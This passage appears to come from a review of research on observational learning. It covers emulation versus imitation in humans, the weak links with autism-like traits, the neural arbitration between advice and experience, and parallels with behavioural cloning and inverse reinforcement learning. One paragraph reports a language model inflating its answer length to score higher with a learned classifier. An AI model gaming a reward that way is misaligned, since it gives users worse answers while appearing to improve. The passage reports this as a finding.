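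Wu, Oh and colleagues used the token task to find out whether a person's strategy is related to autism-like traits. These are traits associated with autism, such as difficulty with social cues, that people without a diagnosis also have to varying degrees. The researchers ran the task online, first with 943 adults and then with another 352. The first sample came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, websites where people do short tasks for pay, and the second came from Prolific alone (Dolan, 2024, *Autistic traits linked to specific pattern of social learning, study finds*).

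### Autism-like traits and emulation

Participants filled in the Social Responsiveness Scale, a questionnaire about social difficulties. The researchers used factor analysis, which finds items that tend to go together, to separate autism-like traits from related symptoms, according to an abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Leveraging social cognitive neuroscience tools to characterize heterogeneity in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2024).

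*Emulation and Imitation during Observational Learning* grouped people by the model that best described their choices and compared the groups' autism-like traits. On average, trait scores were lowest among people who emulated and highest among those who did not learn from the demonstrator at all. The paper also compared these traits with each person's emulation bias, which is how much they generally favoured emulation over imitation. People with more autism-like traits tended to have a lower emulation bias.

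An earlier analysis of 901 people, *Computational Characterization of Social Inference Deficits Associated With Autism Traits* (Charpentier, Wu and colleagues, 2022), found a weak correlation of −0.15 between autism-like traits and emulation bias (95% confidence interval about −0.22 to −0.09). Differences in traits therefore account for about 2% of the differences in emulation bias. Of two people picked at random, the one with more autism-like traits would have the lower emulation bias about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if traits and bias were unrelated. Wu told Dolan that the task might one day help to diagnose or assess autism if the findings hold in diagnosed people. To be useful for that, it would have to separate people far better than this.

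The relationship was weak, but it appeared in both samples and held when the researchers controlled for how random people's choices were and for simple habits such as favouring one side. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society abstract, the link was with the social difficulties typical of autism and not with social anxiety, which can also make people avoid or misread others.

The same abstract describes the difference as reduced emulation but not reduced imitation. Emulation bias measures a lean between the two, but a lower bias does not necessarily mean more imitation, because people can also ignore the demonstrator. Wu told Dolan that some participants always chose the same colour or repeated their own last choice, whatever they had watched, and that this behaviour was also associated with autism-like traits. Dolan's opening summary, that people with autistic traits tend to favour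 imitation, leaves these participants out.

People who ignore the demonstrator also complicate the correlation, because their choices contain almost no information about whether they would rather copy or infer a goal. The model's estimate of their emulation bias therefore means little. Controlling for simple habits reduces this problem, but the correlation is easier to interpret among people who learned something.

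### Why older studies report "intact emulation"

Research on autistic people's movements seems to have found the opposite. Forbes, Pan and Hamilton (2016), in *Reduced Mimicry to Virtual Reality Avatars in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, had 26 autistic and 25 non-autistic adults play a pointing game. An animated figure pointed to three of four targets. Between targets, it lifted its hand either high above the table or only slightly. Participants then pointed to the same targets, with instructions to copy only where the figure pointed.

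Both groups also copied how the figure moved, lifting their fingers higher after watching a high movement. The autistic group did this less, although the difference narrowly missed the usual cut-off for significance (p = 0.051). The autistic group pointed to a wrong target on 3.9% of trials, compared with 2.3% for the other group, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.14). Forbes and colleagues describe this as reduced mimicry with intact emulation, and cite Edwards's meta-analysis of 53 studies, which found the same pattern.

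The conflict with the token task arises largely because "emulation" means different things in the two tasks. In the pointing game, it means reproducing a visible goal, namely which targets the figure touched. People can do this by choosing what the demonstrator chose without knowing why, which counts as imitation in the token task.

| What the learner does | Name in movement research | Name in the token task | Finding |
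|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the way the demonstrator moved | Mimicry | Not measured | Weaker in autistic people |
| Picks the target the demonstrator picked | Emulation | Imitation | No clear difference in autistic people, and no link with autism-like traits |
| Infers a hidden goal and finds another way to reach it | Seldom tested | Emulation | Weaker in people with more autism-like traits |

The second row shows that the two kinds of research agree where they overlap. However, the pointing game is a weak test of whether autistic people copy choices as well as others do, because both groups were right more than 95% of the time, which left little room for a difference to appear.

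A few older experiments did require people to work out an intention. Gowen (2012), in *Imitation in autism*, describes one in which children judged why someone was picking up an object such as a telephone. Autistic children did as well as others when the grip suited the object's normal use, but worse when it suggested the person only meant to move it. In another experiment, most children copied intentional actions more often than accidental ones, while autistic children copied both equally.

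These results resemble the token-task finding more than the pointing game's results do, but Gowen's explanation for them doesn't apply to the token task. Gowen argues that autistic people pay less attention to the speed and shape of a movement and so miss what it reveals about intentions. In the token task, the demonstrator presses a button the same way whatever the goal, so observers can infer the goal only from which machine the demonstrator chose and what each machine pays out. If people with more autism-like traits infer goals less in that task, the reason must be something other than how they read movements.

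### What is known about diagnosed groups

Wu, Oh and colleagues did not confirm whether any of their participants had an autism diagnosis. Wu told Dolan in 2024 that some might, and that an immediate next step was to test diagnosed people. No study that gives diagnosed people the token task appears to have been published yet. The chapter on observational learning in Wu's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Large-Scale Computational Phenotyping of Social Cognition in Autism*, still relies on the two general-population samples.

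Another chapter of the thesis does include autistic adults, and its results suggest a possible explanation to rule out. Wu used remote eye-tracking to record where more than 1,300 people looked while they watched videos of group conversations. Autistic people looked less at whoever was speaking and more at irrelevant distractions. If something similar happened in the token task, an observer might miss some of the demonstrator's choices. This would affect emulation more than one-step imitation, because emulation often depends on combining several choices, while one-step imitation usually requires only the latest one. Emulation could then be weaker even in people who reason normally about the choices they notice.

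Studies of observational learning in diagnosed groups mostly test whether autistic people can learn by watching at all. Iaquinta, Pullano and colleagues (2026), in *Learning by Social Interactions*, reviewed 22 of them and concluded that they can, especially after training in skills such as paying attention and imitating. In one study, autistic children learned 94% of the words that a virtual teacher taught only to a robot classmate. But 14 of the 22 studies had no comparison group and only two to six autistic participants each, and the other eight had at most 24 each. The material to be learned ranged from sight words to video games and fear. None of the review's five categories covers comparisons between people who copy and people who infer goals.

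*Unpredictable preferences, not flawed learning, drive social misunderstandings in autism* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger study by Cahalan and colleagues of how autistic teenagers learn what other people like. The 202 autistic teenagers guessed how much another teenager liked various foods and activities, and saw the true rating after each guess. The model that best described their learning was the same one that described 191 non-autistic adults. Both groups used each answer to improve their guesses about similar items.

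Both groups also found autistic teenagers harder to predict, probably because autistic teenagers' tastes varied more. This suggests that part of the difficulty comes from the person being predicted rather than the learner. It also revises a result that Rosenblau, the senior author, reported in the 2024 programme of the Cognitive Neuroscience Society while the modelling was still under way, which was that autistic teenagers relied more on their own preferences when guessing other people's.

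The experiment resembles the first stage of Collette and colleagues' food experiment, in which observers learned the demonstrators' tastes before the main game. This experiment is less informative about emulation, because participants saw the right answer each time and never had to infer it from someone's choices. It also compared teenagers with adults, so an effect of age could hide an effect of autism. Within the autistic group, those with more autistic traits adjusted their guesses more slowly.

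### Learning from others or from one's own results

In the token task, people can learn only by watching others. Outside the laboratory, they usually have their own experience as well, and they may differ in how much they trust it. Charpentier, Wu and colleagues compared learning from others with learning from experience in their 2024 task with boxes and tokens, first in 126 people and then in another 493.

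One of two tokens, orange or blue, was more likely to pay out. The partner knew which token was better but had to learn which box tended to produce it. Over 160 trials, the better token changed once within each 20-trial block and also between blocks.

Participants chose between tokens while the partner chose between boxes, so participants couldn't copy the partner's choice. To learn by watching in this task, they had to infer what the partner wanted, as in emulation. Suppose the partner opens the left box and gets an orange token. The partner probably wants orange if they open the same box next time, and blue if they switch.

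The researchers varied how reliable each source of information was. Each box gave its usual colour either 80% or 60% of the time, which made the partner's behaviour easier or harder to interpret. The better token paid out on 80% or 60% of trials, which made participants' own results a more or less reliable guide. On average, participants chose the better token 58% of the time in the first study and 60% in the second. They were close to guessing just after the better token changed and improved over the next eight trials, so they learned a little.

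When the two sources pointed to different tokens, participants followed the partner 51% of the time in the first study and 49% in the second. Their reliance shifted with the evidence:

- When their own recent results were inconsistent, they relied less on those results and more on the partner.
- When the boxes' recent results were inconsistent, they relied less on the partner, but they did not rely more on their own results. They relied slightly less on those too.

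Losing trust in the partner did not make people rely more on themselves, although it should have if they simply moved control from one source to the other. The researchers had expected watching to be the more demanding strategy, so participants may have become less certain in general when watching got harder, but the experiment did not test this.

### Five kinds of learner

An even split between the two sources could mean that everyone used both, or that some people used one and some the other. The researchers therefore fitted five models to each person's choices and grouped people by the model that fit best.

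| Group | What its members do | First study (126) | Second study (493) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic arbitration | Give more weight to whichever source is currently more reliable | 21% | 27% |
| Fixed mixture | Use both sources in constant proportions | 11% | 32% |
| Watching only | Infer the partner's goal and ignore their own rewards | 32% | 19% |
| Own rewards only | Repeat what paid and ignore the partner | 17% | 5% |
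| Non-learners | Follow habits that have nothing to do with which token is better | 20% | 17% |

No group made up more than a third of either sample. The non-learners' habits included favouring one colour or one side, pressing the same side as last time, and copying the side the partner had just pressed. Copying the partner's side was useless because the computer randomised the sides. After the better token changed, the dynamic arbitration group improved fastest and the non-learners hardly improved.

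Researchers often exclude people who perform this badly, as Levy and colleagues did in the fishing game. Charpentier, Wu and colleagues warn that these exclusions can remove the people whose traits researchers want to study, and their own results support the warning.

### Traits and anxiety across the groups

Participants also completed questionnaires on depression, general anxiety, social anxiety and social difficulties. The researchers pooled the answers of 568 people from the two studies and used factor analysis to reduce them to eight dimensions. Two of these accounted for most of the differences between the groups. One was autism-like traits, and the other was an aspect of trait anxiety (a person's usual level of anxiety) that mainly concerned disturbing or obsessive thoughts.

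Non-learners scored about half a standard deviation higher on autism-like traits than people who used a fixed mixture. They also scored about 0.64 standard deviations lower on the anxiety dimension than the dynamic arbitration group. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender, education and cognitive ability.

The link between autism-like traits and not learning matches the results from the token task. However, people who only watched had more autism-like traits than people who used a fixed mixture (p = 0.049). If these traits mainly made it harder to infer goals, people who relied entirely on inferring a partner's goal should not have had more of them than people who did so only part of the time. The traits might instead be related to how readily people combine different sources of information. But the evidence for the difference between these two groups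 is weak, and the two tasks differ in many other ways.

Surprisingly, the most flexible group scored highest on anxiety, which earlier research had linked to difficulty adapting when circumstances change. The researchers suggest that anxious people may look for more information after a large change, which would help them adapt. However, the groups did not differ in their total scores on the usual trait anxiety questionnaire (p = 0.67). The difference appeared only after factor analysis separated one aspect of anxiety from related symptoms such as depression. The analysis was exploratory and had to combine both samples, so no independent sample has confirmed the result.

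Inattention could also explain the differences involving non-learners. Someone who clicks through an online study without concentrating will look like a non-learner, and may also answer the questionnaires carelessly. The researchers included three questions to catch careless answers, but they still caution that poor learning in this group could come from low motivation or limited working memory, among other causes.

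### Weighing other people against experience in the brain

Diaconescu, Stecy and colleagues (2020) studied a similar conflict in *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems*, using advice instead of choices. In their study, 48 adults predicted whether a card would be blue or green and bet up to ten points on each prediction. Participants could use the colours of earlier cards or a video of an adviser, who had better information but at times had a reason to mislead them. Each source went through stable and volatile periods.

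In the model that described participants best, each source counts in proportion to its precision, which is high when the source gives a confident prediction. A further number, ζ, measures how much a person favours advice regardless of its precision:

weight on advice = ζ × precision of advice / (ζ × precision of advice + precision of own estimate)

If the precisions are 6 and 4, advice gets 60% of the weight when ζ is 1 and 75% when ζ is 2. The formula can also be written as a logistic curve of the difference in log precision plus log ζ, so log ζ has the same function here as emulation bias has in the token task.

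People varied widely in how much they leaned toward advice. The average log ζ was 1.03, which gives advice about 74% of the weight when both sources are equally precise. Someone one standard deviation below the average would give it 45%, and someone one standard deviation above, 91%. Some of this spread is estimation error, but a person's standing lean can evidently matter as much as how reliable the sources are.

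The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and part of the midbrain were more active as participants came to rely more on their own experience. The amygdala, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the right vlPFC and the front part of the right TPJ were more active as they came to rely more on advice. Charpentier and colleagues also found their strongest signal for emulation reliability in the right vlPFC, and the activity there overlapped with the area that Lee and colleagues had linked to arbitration between habit and planning.

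The token studies left open whether such signals merely reflect confidence. Diaconescu and colleagues used the size of each bet as a measure of confidence and found that activity in many of these regions, including the amygdala and midbrain, followed the balance between sources more closely than it followed bet size. This makes confidence a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because bet size measures confidence only roughly.

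The newer *Neuro-computations of Observational Learning vs. Experiential Learning* (2025) reports brain scans of people combining what they learned from watching a partner with what they learned from their own rewards. The task is a hunt for pearls, with corals in place of the boxes and shells in place of the tokens. Signals for a shell's value appeared in the dmPFC, the TPJ and the neighbouring superior temporal gyrus when people based that value on what the partner seemed to want, and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex when they based it on their own results. The superior temporal gyrus and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex also had signals for the combined value.

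These locations fit the idea that the mentalizing network helps people infer goals, but they show only where the brain values the options, not how it divides control between strategies. In a conference poster on the same study, *Neuro-computational Mechanism of Reliability-based Arbitration between Observational and Experiential Learning*, Wu, Charpentier and O'Doherty list the search for reliability signals as the next step. They scanned 32 people and found that dynamic arbitration fitted the data best. They also found that people sometimes chose whichever shell the partner had just received, whether or not the partner wanted it, a shortcut that could be mistaken for learning from the partner. People who used this shortcut more tended to infer goals less (r = −0.61).

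### What a winning model can hide

The pearl study, like most studies, selects one model for its whole sample. But if its participants resemble those in the larger online samples, only about seven to nine of the 32 would belong in a dynamic arbitration group. The model that best fits a whole sample may not describe how most of its members choose, or even how any of them do.

Suppose that half of a sample always emulates and half always imitates. A model of pure emulation or pure imitation would fit only half the sample. An arbitration model can fit everyone by giving some people a very high emulation bias and others a very low one, so it would probably perform best in a model comparison even though no one in the sample ever changes strategy. This limits what the 2020 token studies can show about individuals, since Wu, Oh and colleagues later found that some people doing the same task mainly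 imitated and others mainly emulated.

Diaconescu and colleagues' results show how a decisive winner can coexist with variety. They were more than 99% sure that their best model was the most common of the nine they tested. Yet its estimated share of the population was 63%. A simpler arbitration model that did not track volatility had 15%, and the three models that used only advice had 13% between them. (The method gives every model about 2% even if it fits nobody, so the smallest shares mean little.)

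### How reliable the groups are

Sorting people individually avoids this problem but creates others. Charpentier, Wu and colleagues tested their method on groups of 100 simulated learners, and the model it assigned most often was always the one that had generated the behavior. The method could have misclassified 30 of the learners and still passed this test. The result is therefore better evidence for conclusions about large groups than for any one person's label.

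Individual labels are probably least certain for the two groups that use both sources. The models for these groups had almost the same average fit, and the method assigns each person to the most likely group even when another is nearly as likely. The method also takes into account how common it estimates each strategy to be, so ambiguous cases tend to end up in the larger groups, and a person's label can depend partly on who else took part.

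This might help explain why the proportions changed so much between the studies. The fixed-mixture group grew from 11% to 32%, far too large a change to be due to chance in samples of this size, while the group that used only their own rewards shrank from 17% to 5%. Participants in the second study were also about four years younger on average. Whatever the reason, the percentages are not good estimates of how common each strategy is in the general population.

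Whether someone is classified as using one source or two depends partly on how much data there is. The watching-only model has two parameters and the mixture models have six. If someone gives their own rewards only a little weight, 160 choices may not be enough to justify the four extra parameters, and the method will then put them in the watching-only group. With more trials, it might classify the same person as a mixer.

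Some checks support the groups. When the researchers left out one block of trials at a time and predicted it from the others, each group's own model predicted best on average. Choices simulated from each group's model also reproduced that group's behaviour, and the match disappeared when the researchers shuffled people between groups at random. However, they had sorted people using all their choices, including those in the blocks they later predicted, so the prediction test was not fully independent. The results show that people in different groups behaved differently during the session, but not that they have lasting styles of learning.

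To find that out, researchers would need to give the same people the task again weeks later and see whether they fell into the same groups. Wu's thesis reports such a retest for questionnaires on autistic traits, but neither of the large online studies appears to have retested learning strategies. If many people changed groups, that would help explain the weak links with autism-like traits, because an unstable measure of strategy cannot correlate strongly with other measures. For now, a continuous measure such as emulation bias has an advantage over group labels because it does not force people near a boundary into one group.

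## The same choice in machines that learn from people

Engineers can train a machine to copy what people do, which is called behavioural cloning, or to infer people's goals from their behaviour and pursue those goals, which is called inverse reinforcement learning.

For behavioural cloning, engineers collect examples of situations and of what the demonstrator did in each. They use these to train a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in a situation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the quantity that the training minimises:

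loss = −average of log P(demonstrator's action | situation)

In behavioural cloning, the loss falls as the policy gives more probability to what the demonstrator did. Engineers also use this method on language models in supervised fine-tuning, where they train a model to reproduce answers written by experts. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) classes this as a form of behavioural cloning.

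In inverse reinforcement learning, the system infers a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes. It then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find actions that score well, which may differ from the demonstrator's.

### Where the analogy is loose

One-step imitation can only repeat a choice the demonstrator has already made, while a cloned policy produces an action in any situation, based on similar situations in its training data.

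A cloned policy could even learn to emulate, although its training only rewards predicting actions. Suppose engineers trained one on thousands of blocks of the token task, with inputs including the machines' odds and the demonstrator's earlier choices. To predict the next choice well, the policy would have to track which colour the demonstrator wanted. It would then favour the right machine even in a pair the demonstrator had not yet faced in that block.

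Engineers often use inverse reinforcement learning just to imitate better. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the inferred reward then doesn't have to match what the demonstrator wanted, as long as it helps the machine imitate. The match matters only when the purpose is to learn someone's preferences.

### How small errors grow

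Cloning's best-known weakness is that a policy's own actions determine which situations come next. If the newcomer from the earlier example copies the neighbour's route turn by turn, one wrong turn leads to a street where the neighbour never walked. The newcomer then has nothing to copy and is likely to go further astray. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors compound and that the bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the task's length.

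Suppose a policy makes a mistake on 1% of steps and never recovers from one. On average, it will be off course for about half a step in a 10-step task and about 37 steps in a 100-step task. Making the task ten times as long means about 70 times as many steps off course.

Ross and Bagnell's solution was to train over several rounds and gradually hand control from the expert to the learned policy. The policy is then trained in the situations its own actions create.

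In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) explain that this problem is relatively mild when actions are discrete, like chess moves or words. They cite *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) as showing that a longer task may then not make it worse if training minimises the log loss given above. For continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, they prove that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a physical system that dampens disturbances by itself.

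Their proof covers any smooth, deterministic policy that a machine learns from demonstrations alone, including through inverse reinforcement learning. Inferring the goal is therefore not enough to prevent drift. The machine also needs practice, more varied demonstrations or a more complex policy, such as one that commits to several actions at a time.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* cites compounding error as a reason to prefer inverse reinforcement learning to fine-tuning. This argument is weaker for language models than for robots, because text is discrete and engineers usually train on it with log loss. The human experiments don't help settle this, because an observer's choice in the token task didn't affect which machines appeared next.

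### Many goals can explain the same choices

Inverse reinforcement learning has the opposite problem, because several reward functions can fit the same behaviour equally well. In the three-choice example from the token task, a demonstrator who gets 10 cents for green and nothing for other colours prefers the middle machine to the left one, and the left one to the right one. A demonstrator who gets 10 cents for green and 7 for blue ranks the machines in the same order, so an observer could not distinguish the two demonstrators however many perfect choices they made between these machines.

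| Machine | Average payoff if only green pays | Average payoff if green pays 10 and blue 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 7.5 cents | 7.9 cents |
| Left | 2.0 cents | 7.3 cents |
| Right | 0.5 cents | 1.9 cents |
| New machine A: always blue | 0 cents | 7.0 cents |
| New machine B: green half the time, otherwise red | 5.0 cents | 5.0 cents |

The difference matters when new machines are introduced, because the first demonstrator would choose B over A and the second would choose A over B. A system that inferred the wrong reward would have predicted every earlier choice correctly but would choose badly here. The token task avoided this problem because observers knew that exactly one colour was valuable.

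The system also needs an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want. Most methods assume that people choose the best option with some random error. Skalse and Abate argue that no simple assumption fully captures human behaviour, and that a wrong one can lead to wrong conclusions about preferences. The goal-inference learner described earlier is an extreme case because it assumes a perfect demonstrator. If a demonstrator who wants green mistakenly picks the right-hand machine over the left-hand one just once, the learner becomes certain that the goal is red.

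Learning both the reward and the person's errors from behaviour alone does not solve this. A demonstrator who loves green and always picks the best machine for getting it behaves exactly like one who hates green and always picks the worst machine for avoiding it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved related impossibility results in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Skalse and Abate summarise these results as showing that a preference for simple explanations still leaves degenerate solutions that fit the behaviour.

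Some apparent mistakes come from false beliefs. If the neighbour avoids the park because they wrongly think it is closed, a system that assumes they know it is open will conclude that they dislike parks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes research that traces poor choices by professional tennis players to distorted beliefs. Demonstrators may also still be learning what to do. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if a system knows only that the demonstrator's total losses from mistakes grow slowly, it can work out their favourite action in each situation but generally not how they rank the other actions.

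People seem to handle this better. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites research in which people had little trouble allowing for each other's errors. The token task could not test this ability because its demonstrator never made mistakes.

### Inferring rewards to train language models

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) compares the two methods on language models, using questions with expert answers but no reasoning. One copy of each model learned by cloning the answers. Another wrote out its reasoning before answering, and a critic tried to tell its answer from the expert's. The model earned a reward when the critic chose wrongly or called a tie, and the model and critic both kept training. The last column shows models trained with a program that checks answers.

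| Task | Cloning | Inferred reward | Checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining four numbers to make 24 (1.5 billion parameters) | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics problems (7 billion parameters) | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems judged better than the expert's (7 billion parameters) | 5.9% | 25.0% | Not possible |

This partly resembles emulation, because the model finds its own way to the kind of result the expert produced. The extra practice alone does not explain the gains. Another method also let models practise, but based the reward on the model's own estimate of how likely the expert's answer was, and it did worse on all three tasks. However, the critic learns what expert answers look like, which may differ from what the expert was trying to achieve.

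Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred a reward from experts' worked solutions. They tried three versions, and the best one beat cloning in seven of nine combinations of model and task. The gains were about 14 to 16 percentage points in school arithmetic, but at most 2.5 points in the other four cases, close to the margin of error. The method counted a model's solution as good if its final answer matched the expert's, which is nearly the same as having an answer key.

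The inferred reward could also be a poor guide to accuracy. When Fanconi and colleagues scored every piece of text instead of only the end of the solution, one model's accuracy in arithmetic was 38.4%, compared with 70.1% for cloning. They also saw training runs in which the reward rose without a lasting improvement in accuracy.

### Cloning first, then inferring a reward

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) combined the two methods. Despite the title, the demonstrations came from another AI model, GPT-5.1, which wrote answers for adults and for children. A small language model first cloned these answers. The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish the demonstrations from the small model's own answers, using eight features that included helpfulness, harmlessness and length. The more the small model's answers resembled the demonstrations,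 the higher its reward.

The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, leaving out ties. A figure of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Inferred reward only | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Cloning, then inferred reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |

With many demonstrations, cloning did better than the inferred reward alone, and combining the two did best. The inferred reward did better than cloning when there were few demonstrations, and starting with cloning added almost nothing to it. As in the human results, a mixture can beat either method alone. But the researchers fixed the order of the methods in advance, and the model never chose between them.

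The same experiment shows the risk of pursuing a reward that only partly matches the goal. The classifier had learned to score longer answers as more expert. When the researchers stopped updating the classifier, the model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 text tokens (words or parts of words), although the demonstrations averaged 532. The classifier rated these answers as more expert than the experts' own, but the judge preferred them to the original model's only 58.1% of the time. Regular updates kept the average length near 648 text tokens and produced the 85.8% in the table.

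### Learning generosity from a cooking game

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used inverse reinforcement learning to infer something closer to a human value. They recruited 300 people in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a game in which two chefs cook onion soup in separate kitchens. One chef has a much longer walk to the onions. The other can help by leaving an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this leaves less time for their own cooking. Players didn't know that their partner was a computer program.

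In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players 0.14. The researchers inferred a separate reward function for each group. The one for Latino players gave more value to an onion on the bridge and to the other chef holding one. In six new kitchen layouts, without further training, an agent that used this function also favoured sharing more than one that used the White players' function.

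The researchers then gave the agents a different task, in which they could keep money or donate it to a poorer agent. The agent trained on Latino players donated more often. However, the researchers had translated the rewards by hand, turning "the other agent has an onion" into "the other agent has the resource". Much of the generalisation from soup to money therefore came from this translation.

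Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that cloning would also have reproduced each group's average behaviour. They argue that a reward function transfers better to new situations. This is plausible, but all four agents they compared used inverse reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not show how a cloned agent would have done.

The rewards may also not represent lasting values. Players who had received help in the second round shared more in the third, and by then the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. The researchers did not ask players why they shared. Someone might share out of concern for the other chef, a sense of fairness or a wish to stop the calls for help, and these motives would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. The groups' averages also differed by less than half a standard deviation, so a group's reward function is a poor guide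 to what any one member values.

### Do AI agents switch between copying and inferring?

No study appears to have given AI agents the token task or a similar test of whether they copy choices or infer goals. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) tested how language models learn from one another. Groups of ten agents chose among 25 options for 100 rounds, and each agent could look up another's latest choice and the reward it earned. Because the rewards were visible, agents could use vicarious reward learning and did not need to infer a goal.

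A simple algorithm earned more when it could watch others, but the three language models did not clearly benefit. They earned 30% to 52% less per unit of text they generated, although the drop was statistically significant only for GPT-OSS-20B. In 93% of comparable cases, the options its agents copied were better than anything they had found alone, but the group then settled on a few options and stopped looking for better ones.

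There also appears to be no working AI system that switches between cloning and reward inference based on how reliable each is. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) distinguishes copying actions from copying goals and proposes a controller called System M to coordinate learning by observation with learning by action. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) covers a different choice, in which robots decide when to explore alone and when to learn from a teacher.

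A model of human behaviour in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. People searched a grid for treasure, and to get past a barrier they needed an amulet from one of several wizards. At each step they could move, or watch another character who usually knew which wizard had it. The model infers what that character wants and knows, and keeps watching only if this should cost less overall than acting now. Across four experiments, its predictions of how long people would watch correlated with their actual watching times at 0.90 to 0.95. A version that ignored the costs watched for too long. The model therefore weighs costs, which is what the fishing game was designed to test for, but it decides whether to watch, not whether to copy.

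### What the human results can support

The token studies show that copying and goal inference can work together when the demonstrator is an expert, there are only three possible goals and the odds are visible. Engineers could reasonably try a similar combination in a machine. The results do not show that such a machine would be safe, and some features of the reliability rule could make it unsafe.

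Emulation reliability measures confidence in an inference, not its accuracy. In the earlier example, it would be highest after the demonstrator's single slip, so the rule would give emulation more control when its inference was wrong. A rule for machines would need to check inferences against later behaviour and allow for demonstrators' mistakes.

The rule also divides all control between the two strategies. In an unfamiliar situation, a cloned policy may have no relevant examples and an inferred reward may be wrong, in which case shifting control between them would not help. A person could stop or ask for advice, but the rule includes neither option, and the token task did not offer them to observers.

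Being faithful to people's values is harder still. In the token task, the experimenters set the goal, and the observer earned money by pursuing the same goal as the person they watched. People's real goals can conflict, change and harm others. If a machine correctly inferred that someone wanted to rob a neighbour, emulating that person well would make it more dangerous.
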